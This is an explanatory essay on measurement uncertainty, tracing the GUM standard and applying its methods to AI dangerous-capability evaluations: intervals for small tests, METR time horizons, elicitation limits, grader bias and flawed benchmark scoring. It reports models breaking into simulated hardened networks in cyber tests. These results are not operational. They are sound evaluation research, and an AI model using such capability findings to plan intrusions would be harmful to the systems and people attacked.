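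By then the committee had given the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which was closer to industry and commerce, the job of writing a detailed guide. Eleven experts from four international bodies began work in Paris in October 1986, with Collé as chair. They wrote for national laboratories and the calibration laboratories one level below them. ISO published the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, known as the GUM, in 1993 and a corrected version in 1995. The GUM appeared in the name of seven organizations that covered physics, chemistry, clinical chemistry, electrical engineering and legal metrology.

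NIST adopted the GUM approach before the GUM was published. Most of its results already included some statement of uncertainty, but it had never had a uniform approach, and NIST's *Uncertainty of Measurement Results* reports that American industry was asking for one. In 1992 NIST's director, John Lyons, appointed a committee to assess whether the GUM approach would meet customers' needs. The committee concluded that it would, and a NIST-wide policy took effect that October. Two committee members wrote a short version of the GUM for working scientists, and NIST distributed more than 40,000 copies.

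### How the method works

The GUM procedure starts by defining the measurand, the quantity someone intends to measure. The definition needs more detail when the measurement must be more precise. To measure a one-meter steel bar to the nearest millimeter, "the length of the bar" is enough. To measure it to the nearest micrometer, the definition must include the temperature and pressure, because the bar's length changes with both. Many reports of AI results omit this step. For example, OpenAI's 100% and Anthropic's 54% on ExploitBench are values of different measurands.

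Next comes the measurement model, an equation that connects the measurand to everything that feeds into it:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N)

Suppose a technician wants the mass of a metal weight and compares it on a balance with a reference weight that a calibration laboratory has certified. The model is

m = m_ref + d + b

where m_ref is the certified mass, d is the average difference that the balance shows, and b is a correction for the buoyancy of air. Each input needs a standard uncertainty, which is an uncertainty in the form of a standard deviation.

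For d, the technician repeats the comparison ten times and finds that the readings have a standard deviation of 0.095 mg. The standard uncertainty of their average is 0.095 mg/√10, or 0.030 mg. This is a Type A evaluation because it uses statistical analysis of repeated observations.

The other two inputs need Type B evaluations, meaning any other method. These draw on sources such as certificates, handbooks, manufacturers' specifications, earlier data and experience. The reference weight's certificate gives an uncertainty of 0.050 mg, equal to two standard deviations, so the standard uncertainty is 0.025 mg. The technician knows the conditions in the room well enough to be sure that the buoyancy correction is wrong by at most 0.010 mg in either direction, but has no reason to favor any value within those limits. The technician therefore assumes a uniform distribution, whose standard deviation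 is its half-width divided by √3, or about 0.006 mg.

A Type B evaluation, which relies on careful judgment, can be as reliable as one based on a small sample of readings. JCGM notes that a standard deviation calculated from ten readings is itself uncertain by 24%, and that fifty readings reduce this only to 10%.

To combine the inputs, the technician uses the law of propagation of uncertainty. For independent inputs it is

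u_c² = c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂² + … + c_N²u_N²

Each c is a sensitivity coefficient, the amount by which the result changes when that input changes by one unit (in calculus, the partial derivative ∂f/∂x). Here a milligram of error in any input produces a milligram of error in the mass, so every coefficient is 1. The coefficients matter more in other models, such as electrical power, which is voltage squared divided by resistance. A 1% error in the voltage shifts the power by about 2%, twice as much as a 1% error in the resistance does.

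For the weighing, the combined standard uncertainty is

u_c = √(0.030² + 0.025² + 0.006²) ≈ 0.0395 mg

The technician then multiplies the combined standard uncertainty by a coverage factor k, usually between 2 and 3, to get an expanded uncertainty U that should cover most of the plausible values. With k = 2, U is 0.079 mg. If the combined distribution is roughly normal and is based on enough data, k = 2 gives about 95% coverage.

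Written out line by line, these figures form an uncertainty budget:

| Source | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty | Share of combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter of ten comparisons | Type A | 0.030 mg | 58% |
| Reference weight | Type B, from its certificate | 0.025 mg | 40% |
| Air buoyancy | Type B, from assumed limits | 0.006 mg | 2% |
| Combined | | 0.0395 mg | 100% |
| Expanded, k = 2 | | 0.079 mg | |

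The budget shows the technician where more work would help. Better control of the air in the room would barely reduce the combined uncertainty. Making forty comparisons instead of ten would cut it to 0.030 mg, but no number of comparisons could bring it below 0.026 mg, because repeating them does not reduce the uncertainty of the reference weight.

The technician adds squares because independent errors partly cancel. English officials who tested gold coins in bulk from the twelfth century onward did not know this. According to Stigler, they multiplied the allowance for one coin by the number of coins, when they should have multiplied it by the square root of that number. The tolerance for a batch of 100 coins was therefore ten times too large, and there is some evidence that masters of the mint learned to make their coins slightly light.

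Errors that share a cause do not cancel, and the full version of the law has extra terms for them. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series, all calibrated against one standard that is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. Treating their errors as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for the total resistance. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because an error in the standard makes all ten calibrated values wrong in the same direction.

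### Why the random and systematic split had to go

Before INC-1, metrologists usually classified uncertainties as random or systematic. The working group thought "systematic uncertainty" was misleading and advised against the term. One problem is that the label depends on who is measuring. When the calibration laboratory weighed the reference weight, some of the error was random, because it came from scatter between readings. Once that error is in the certificate, it shifts every later weighing with that reference weight by the same amount, so for the technician it is systematic. Types A and B describe how somebody arrived at a number, and that does not change when another laboratory uses the number.

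The old split also did not settle how to combine the two kinds. From the same three inputs, a laboratory that counted only the scatter would report 0.030 mg, one that added the figures directly would report 0.061 mg, and one that followed INC-1 would report 0.0395 mg. A customer comparing the three certificates could not tell whether one laboratory measured better than the others or just calculated its uncertainty differently.

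The GUM still accounts for systematic errors. Laboratories are supposed to look for them, correct the ones they find, and include the uncertainty of each correction in the budget. JCGM discourages laboratories from widening the interval instead of correcting a known error, and from padding the interval to be safe. The next laboratory will use the stated uncertainty as an input, so any padding spreads into its results too. An error that nobody has recognized cannot appear in the budget. Millikan could have listed the viscosity of air as an input, but the uncertainty he believed it had at the time was too small to cover the actual error.

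### The argument about probability

JCGM avoids calling the range that U defines a "confidence interval", because the coverage of a confidence interval makes sense only if every uncertainty component comes from a Type A evaluation. A Type B component describes a degree of belief.

This mixture bothered statisticians of both main schools. Frequentists reserve probability for things that vary when repeated. The error in the reference weight is a fixed number, so to them a probability distribution for it has no clear meaning. Bayesians assign probabilities to fixed unknowns, so they accept Type B evaluations, but they object that the GUM treats repeated readings by frequentist rules and then combines the two types of evaluation. *Evolution of Modern Approaches to Express Uncertainty in Measurement* (Kacker, Sommer and Siebert, 2007) sets out the merits of using Bayesian methods for Type A evaluations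 as well.

The choice changes the numbers when data are scarce. A Bayesian who starts with no information about the weighing gets a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails than the normal distribution. Its standard deviation is √((n − 1)/(n − 3)) times the GUM figure for n readings. With ten readings, the scatter component rises from 0.030 to 0.034 mg and the combined uncertainty from 0.0395 to about 0.043 mg. With four readings, the scatter component would be 73% larger than the GUM figure, and with three or fewer it would not be finite. In the GUM approach, the technician does not change the standard uncertainty but uses a larger k to allow for a small sample.

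JCGM responded in 2008 with a supplement that describes a Monte Carlo method. The analyst assigns a probability distribution to every input, draws one random value from each, and puts the values through the measurement model. After many repetitions, the outputs form a distribution for the quantity being measured, and the range that holds the middle 95% of them can serve as the interval. The method works for strongly curved models and lopsided results, where the simpler formula can fail, and JCGM treats it as the reference for checking that formula. A second supplement, from 2011, extends the method to measurements with several outputs.

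The 2008 supplement leans Bayesian because it also represents repeated readings with distributions that describe what the analyst knows. This made the approach more coherent, but it meant that the guide and its supplement could give different uncertainties for the same ten readings.

The revision is still under way. In 2017 JCGM reorganized its documents into a planned 12-part suite, and in 2023 it issued a new introduction. At that point it had yet to write some of the parts, including one on basic concepts and one on Bayesian methods. BIPM's *JCGM Publications* still lists the 2008 edition as the GUM, and ISO confirmed its own edition, ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2008), in August 2023. But in JCGM's citation record, the text now has the subtitle "The legacy GUM".

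Laboratories have used the GUM for three decades without settling the argument. In the weighing example, the two schools differ by less than a tenth, while the conventions that INC-1 replaced could differ by a factor of two. Statisticians who work on AI evaluation also disagree about Bayesian methods. This history suggests that developers can choose a common convention before those statisticians agree.

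### What the method could do by itself

Nobody had the power to impose the GUM on the world's laboratories. National laboratories adopted it because they had asked for it, helped to write it, and constantly needed to compare results with each other. NIST also had customers who wanted it. By 1997 the GUM had been translated into French, German, Chinese and Italian, and that year the American National Standards Institute adopted it as a national standard.

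Companies further down the chain needed more pressure to change. *Recommended Guide for Determining and Reporting Uncertainties for Balances and Scales* (Miller, 2002) reports that many firms that service weighing equipment had been quoting only the tolerance of their test weights, which is usually a tiny part of the total uncertainty. They changed because manufacturers that followed the ISO 9000 quality standards needed calibrations with stated uncertainties, and because accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 required them. Some complained that the requirement was being forced on them. The firms also struggled with the GUM, which relies on partial derivatives, and few employed a statistician. Miller's guide gave them worksheets to use instead.

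Because laboratories share a common method, a customer can compare two certificates, and a laboratory can take the uncertainty another laboratory reports, divide it by the stated k, and enter it in its own uncertainty budget. Readers can check an uncertainty budget for missing entries. They can't do any of this with system cards that report a ± without saying what it represents, or that leave out the number of runs.

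The method cannot ensure that people fill in the lines honestly. JCGM writes that the quality of a stated uncertainty ultimately depends on the understanding, critical analysis and integrity of the people who assign it. Henrion and Fischhoff published their figures on physical constants seven years before the GUM appeared, so those figures cannot show whether it made scientists less overconfident.

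The first agreement, INC-1, should encourage AI developers because it fits on one page. It took three years, and the full guide took another 13. A similar page for dangerous-capability results could require developers to define the quantity being measured, list every source of error with its size and the method used to estimate it, and state the coverage factor. But a developer could meet all these requirements and still report an error of one percentage point for weak elicitation that actually lowered the model's score by twenty points, and readers couldn't tell unless someone else repeated the test.

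## Calculating an interval for a dangerous-capability score

Metrologists start by defining the quantity they want to measure. Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, did the same for language model tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller proposed treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The test score then estimates the model's average score across that population.

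He splits the score on each question into two parts:

s = x + ε

Here x is the average score the model would get on that question over many attempts, and ε is the luck of a single attempt. The variance of the average score over n questions therefore also has two parts:

Variance = (variance of x + average variance of ε) / n

The first part exists because some questions are harder than others, and the second because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Adding attempts per question reduces only the second part, while adding questions reduces both. If the model attempts each question once and the grader marks it right or wrong, the formula reduces to √(p(1 − p)/n).

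That formula assumes that the questions are independent. Many tests break this assumption because their questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get most of them wrong. Miller adds a correction for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all such pairs

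where s̄ is the average score and each pair counts twice, once in each order. If the model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with about 9,600 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the simple one. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems in ten languages each, it was nearly twice as large, and on a third test it was only 10% larger.

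In cyber tests, the groups might be challenges that target the same piece of software, like the 262 programs in SRE-Bench that come from 19 originals. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a November paper on planning evaluations, has good advice in its title.

### Intervals for small tests

Miller uses a 95% interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. This relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a roughly normal distribution. Dangerous-capability tests often have too few tasks for this approximation to be reliable.

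Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often the intervals from different methods contain the true success rate. They picked 100 true rates at random and simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% interval missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and it missed more often on smaller tests. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing results, also gave poor coverage.

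They recommend either of two replacements when the questions are independent. One is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For a model that solves 12 of 40 tasks, the Wilson interval is 18% to 45%, while the simple formula gives 16% to 44%. For a model that solves 0 of 40, the Wilson interval is 0% to 9%, while the simple formula wrongly gives 0% to 0%, which implies no uncertainty.

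The other replacement is a Bayesian interval. The evaluator starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After S successes in n tasks, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and its middle 95% is the interval. For 12 successes in 40 tasks, this is almost identical to the Wilson interval. Either method takes a line or two of code.

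Accurate intervals are harder to calculate for small tests with grouped questions. In the simulations, Miller's clustered standard error also gave intervals that were too narrow when data were scarce. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had good coverage at every test size.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the simple formula works well for tests with thousands of questions. They do not give a minimum size for using it safely, because that depends on the test and because the better methods do no worse on large tests. That seems like enough reason to use the better methods for tests of any size.

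### Which success rate a safety claim needs

In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published guidance on the statistics of AI tests, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The paper distinguishes two quantities that a single percentage can stand for. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well the model would do on all potential questions similar to those.

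Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different intervals, even though their point estimates are about the same. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from the model answering inconsistently between attempts, so an evaluator can make the interval as narrow as they like by running the same questions more times. For generalized accuracy, the interval also has to cover the chance variation in which questions were included in the test. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

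A rule-out claim needs the upper bound on generalized accuracy. Attackers will not limit themselves to the 40 tasks a developer chose. A developer that doesn't say which quantity it is reporting could run 20 tasks fifty times each, publish a very short error bar, and leave readers thinking it had established how the model does on other tasks.

The guidance also shows how to get more precision from the same data, using a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, this is an equation for the odds of a correct answer:

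log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

In a mixed model, the evaluator estimates an ability for each AI model and assumes that question difficulties follow a bell-shaped distribution. Keller and colleagues tested this approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. In the GPQA-Diamond results that NIST published, the three methods gave similar point estimates of generalized accuracy, but the simple formula gave the widest intervals, averaging repeated attempts gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest.

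The mixed model's extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of question difficulties. With 22 models answering the same questions, an evaluator can check some of these assumptions. A developer with one new model and 20 tasks has much less data to check them with, so the mixed model probably helps least when there is little data.

Uncertainty in a score can come from the choice of questions or from inconsistent answers to the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one on simple tables and one on logical fallacies. They did consistently well on some table questions and consistently badly on others, while their answers to each fallacy question varied more between attempts. Repeated attempts would therefore reduce the uncertainty more for the fallacies, and new questions would reduce it more for the tables.

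Evaluators use dangerous-capability tasks that they can write, run and grade, rather than drawing tasks at random, and neither the simple formula nor the mixed model can correct for this. The interval for generalized accuracy therefore holds only for a population of similar tasks, and it does not show whether real attacks resemble them.

### Two models on 226 hacking challenges

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. The write-up gives no intervals, but the counts are enough to calculate them.

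Astra's score is 38.1%, with a standard error of √(0.381 × 0.619/226), or 3.2 percentage points. If the challenges are independent, its 95% interval runs from 32% to 44%. Sol's score is 15.0%, with an interval from 10% to 20%. The endpoints of the Wilson intervals are within about a point of these, so the choice of formula makes little difference with 226 challenges.

The gap between the models is 23 points. If the models had attempted separate samples of challenges, the standard error of the gap would be √(3.2² + 2.4²), or 4.0 points, and the interval would run from 15 to 31 points. But both models attempted the same challenges, so Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each challenge and calculating the standard error of those differences. If the models tend to do worse on the same challenges, the shared difficulty cancels out and the interval narrows without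 any extra testing.

A paired calculation requires data on which challenges each model solved, and Irregular published only totals. The totals still limit the possible answers. The first three rows of the table assume independent challenges, and the last two show how grouping could affect the result.

| Assumption | 95% interval for the 23-point gap |
|---|---|
| Astra solved every challenge that Sol solved | 18 to 28 points |
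| The models' successes overlap only as much as chance would produce | 15 to 31 points |
| The models solved no challenge in common | 14 to 32 points |
| Chance overlap, with challenges in related groups of four | 11 to 35 points |
| Chance overlap, with grouping as strong as in DROP | −1 to 47 points |

The row for groups of four assumes a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group. The variance is then 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large, so the 226 challenges carry about as much information as 90 independent ones. Astra's interval would widen to 28–48%.

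Astra's improvement holds unless the challenges are grouped as heavily as the questions in DROP, which has about 16 per passage. Such heavy grouping seems unlikely for challenges on varied real systems. Irregular could settle the question by publishing the number of distinct targets and how many challenges both models solved.

### When a model fails every task

The number of tasks matters most when a model solves none of them, because a score of zero looks like proof of safety. Suppose the true success rate is p. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

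(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 20 tasks in an evaluation, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 13.9%. A model that solves one task in eight on average would have about a 7% chance of failing all 20. With no successes, the evaluator needs 59 tasks to bring the bound down to 5% and 299 to bring it down to 1%. The bound for n tasks with no successes is approximately 3/n. To keep the bound at 5%, the evaluator needs 93 tasks if the model solves one and 124 if it solves two.

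Attackers can try a task more than once, so a bound of 14% may be less safe than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 14% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 78% of the time. A developer that sets a limit on a success rate should therefore say how many attempts it assumes an attacker will make.

A developer should choose the method before the test, because different methods give different bounds for the same result, including zero successes. The formula above is the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, method. Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer the Wilson interval because the exact one tends to be too wide. For zero successes in 20 tasks, a one-sided Wilson bound is 12%. But if the true rate were 13%, the model would fail all 20 tasks 6% of the time, and the Wilson bound would wrongly exclude the true rate each time. The exact bound excludes the true rate at most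 5% of the time when tasks are independent, and for a rule-out claim that guarantee is worth a slightly wider interval.

A Bayesian calculation that starts with every rate equally likely gives a bound of 13%. A developer already confident in its model could instead start from a distribution that averages 5% (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19), and the same 20 failures would give a bound of 7%. Half of the support for that bound would come from what the developer believed before it ran the test. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform starting distributions to avoid this.

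FrontierCyber sorts challenges by predicted difficulty, and neither Astra nor Sol solved any in the hardest tier, Elite. Irregular does not give the number of Elite challenges, but it reports that Astra's success rates on the other tiers were 63% on Easy, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard. If those rates count successes in the same way as the totals, they imply that there are at most 26 Elite challenges. Zero successes in 26 would give an upper bound of 11% on the success rate, and zero in 10 would give 26%.

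The tier labels also call for some caution. Sol solved 14% of Easy challenges, 15% of Medium and 17% of Hard, so predicted difficulty had little to do with its success rate. NIST similarly found only a weak relationship between the difficulty ratings given by GPQA-Diamond's question writers and how often the 22 models answered correctly.

### When a model succeeds every time

Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models broke into it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure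 problem stopped the twelfth.

The formula for zero successes can also give a lower bound when every run succeeds. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower bound with 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/12), or 78%. For 11 of 11, it is 76%. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would lower its bound to 66%. AISI's choice to exclude that run is reasonable if the fault was unrelated to the model, and readers can at least tell from the phrase "completed run" that AISI made a choice.

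These bounds apply only to further runs on the same network. AISI tested one hardened network, so the sample size for estimating how many such networks the models could break into is one, and it would still be one after twelve hundred runs on that network. One success would have been enough to show that the models can break into a hardened network at all, and the other runs show that it was not a fluke.

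Small numbers of runs are more of a problem when the results are mixed. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on an earlier AISI network called The Last Ones, and the older version in 3 of 10. The Wilson intervals are 31% to 83% and 11% to 60%. If two equally capable versions made 10 attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, their scores would be at least this far apart more than a third of the time.

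### How METR builds its intervals

METR, the outside evaluator that tested Mythos 5.1, publishes probably the best-known intervals in AI evaluation. Arawjo found no other report that used 95% intervals for its error bars. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's method of measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

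METR gives a model tasks of known length and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a human, h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls off with length. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. Setting the probability to 80% instead gives a shorter horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR calculates the intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which it describes in a March note on its modeling assumptions (METR, 2026). The suite then had about 230 tasks in around 80 families of related tasks, and each model typically attempted each task eight times. METR draws a new set of families at random, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. It then fits the curve again and records the horizon. METR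 repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. Drawing whole families first accounts for the clustering that the simple formula ignores.

The resulting intervals have become very wide. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) wrote of this interval that "we mean those error bars". *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper end is more than twelve times the lower end. This result can't rule out that Opus 4.6 could do a full working week's task.

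The suite had about 230 tasks, but most of them provide little information about a strong model's horizon. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains that the interval depends mainly on tasks of a length at which the model succeeds about half the time. For the latest models those are the longest tasks, and the suite had few of them. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

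In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations of public models. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The bootstrap fits the same kind of curve every time, so its intervals don't account for the possibility that this kind of curve is wrong. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because failures on longer tasks pulled the curve down. Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty for the models barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks and then rose steadily, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from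 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

METR also treats the human time for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in those times, which widened the intervals by 14%. But a systematic error in the times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

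METR also found that, until early March 2026, its own software had mistakenly included a penalty in the fit. Removing it lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. Outsiders could examine these results closely because METR publishes its method.

### More runs or more tasks

Evaluators may object that these methods suit question sets but not agent tasks. A realistic hacking task can take specialists weeks to build and a model many hours to attempt, so a test may have only 20 tasks, and the interval will be very wide. Miller advises that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, the number needed under reasonable assumptions to detect a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time. Building 1,000 hardened company networks for a hacking test would be impractical.

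His formula does show how much precision a limited budget allows. The margins below assume that a model's success rates on different tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. They use the normal approximation, so they are rough for the smallest tests.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | ±22 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | ±15 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | ±14 points |
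| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±13 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | ±11 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±10 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±7 points |

The first few extra attempts on each task narrow the interval a lot. Further attempts narrow it very little, but adding new tasks continues to narrow it. An evaluator who mistakenly treated ten attempts at each of 20 tasks as 200 independent results would report ±7 points, half the correct margin.

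But new tasks cost more than new attempts. Under the same assumptions, the most efficient number of attempts per task is √(2 × the cost of building a task ÷ the cost of one attempt). That is about ten if building a task costs as much as 50 attempts, and two if it costs as much as two attempts.

Miller advises evaluators against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, to reduce the number of attempts they need. Doing so changes the model under test and can increase the variance between questions. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering correctly ranged from 0% to 100% across questions. Lowering the temperature made it always right on half of them and always wrong on the rest, which tripled the part of the variance that extra attempts cannot reduce.

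Better statistics can help when attempts are scarce. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) used five attempts per task to predict measures of repeated success over 60 attempts. Estimating how success rates vary across all the tasks, instead of treating each task separately, cut the error by a factor of two to ten on three datasets. But this method did worse than simple averages on two of the datasets when the evaluator had already run as many attempts as the measure required.

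None of these methods makes a 20-task test precise, but small tests need intervals more than large ones do. With 20 tasks, the margin can be larger than the gap between the score and the danger threshold, whereas with 5,000 questions it is less than 1.5 percentage points and readers lose little if it is left out. Bowyer and colleagues point out that calculating the margin takes almost no effort compared with running the test. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* argues that the tools already exist and that adoption is uneven.

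Developers can also calculate the interval before they build the test. With 20 independent tasks, the exact upper bound is about 14% even if the model fails every task, so the test cannot rule out a 5% success rate. A test with 59 tasks can, but only if the model fails all of them, and a model with a true success rate of 1% would do so only 55% of the time. A test with 124 tasks can rule out a 5% rate even if the model succeeds on two, and the same model would succeed on two or fewer 87% of the time.

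## Errors that more test questions do not reduce

A model that solves 120 of 400 hacking tasks scores 30%, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is 34.5%, below a danger threshold of 40%. But the interval does not account for errors that affect the whole test, such as a compute limit that stops the model too soon or a grader that passes attacks that do not work. Adding another 400 tasks would not remove these errors, because they would affect the new tasks too.

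Evaluators can list these errors in an uncertainty budget, as metrologists do, and recent studies give some idea of how large each one can be.

### Weak elicitation lowers the score

Evaluators usually stop a model after it has used a set number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much that limit affects scores. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, with up to 100 tasks per benchmark and ten attempts per task, and allowed up to 30 million tokens per attempt. Raising the limit from typical levels increased the average score by 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and by 11.7 points on 12 research-level math problems. The gain was about one point or less on two software engineering benchmarks and a medical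 one, so no standard correction would suit every test.

Hacking tests seem to be among the most sensitive to the token limit. All ten models that AISI ran on 71 hacking challenges were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks and found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

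The benefit of a larger budget also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they were not. Attackers often get such feedback because they can see whether an exploit worked.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of task, can also reveal ability that ordinary prompting misses. Before fine-tuning, a small open model in *Cyber-Zero* (2025) solved 2.0% of the challenges in a hacking benchmark on its first attempt. After fine-tuning, it solved 7.7%. The wording of a prompt can also change a result. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, reports that rephrasing an instruction without changing its meaning could make an agent fail.

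Most of these errors lower scores. The main exception is refining prompts on the same tasks used for the final score, which can raise it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in its *Best Practice* guidance to keep separate tasks for the final score.

Readers often cannot tell how hard a developer tried to elicit a model's capabilities. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation for their leading models in late 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their methods, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not mention elicitation.

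### Graders and broken tasks

Evaluators often use an AI model to grade answers that a simple program cannot check. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how the grader's mistakes bias the score. If the grader passes a share q₁ of correct answers and fails a share q₀ of wrong ones, a model with a true success rate θ will on average receive

score = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

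Suppose the grader passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of wrong ones. A model with a true rate of 30% would score 48%, while one with a true rate of 90% would score 84%. An evaluator who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. Here it divides by 0.6, which makes the sampling error about 1.7 times as large. The evaluator also has to add the uncertainty in q₀ and q₁, which are usually estimated from a limited sample of human-checked answers.

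Good graders do much better than this. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark on responding to computer break-ins, had a security expert regrade ten agent runs at each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the AI graders' scores. The average difference was 0.15 points, and the AI graders were slightly stricter. In a dangerous-capability test, grading too strictly makes a model look safer than it is because it understates what the model can do.

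Human graders are not a perfect reference either. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts graded answers to 101 professional tasks. Their agreement was 0.589 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, about the same as the agreement between the experts and the better AI graders. A detailed rubric helps graders agree. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the choice of AI grader accounted for only 0.2% of the variance in exam scores when graders had a rubric. Without one, scores rose and graders disagreed more. Scores can also depend on how a rubric numbers its levels. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering without changing the descriptions, and none of the AI graders it tested was fully immune to the change.

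Faulty tasks can cause much larger errors. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular agent benchmarks and found seven with flawed tasks and seven with flawed scoring. They also corrected CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications. For one type of attack, the scoring software counted an attempt as successful if a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the database had never run it. This overstated performance by 32.5 points, and a separate flaw added 10.

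Errors of this kind can raise or lower a score. In the web-browser section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 tasks no longer worked because websites had changed. That lowered a leading agent's score by 28 points.

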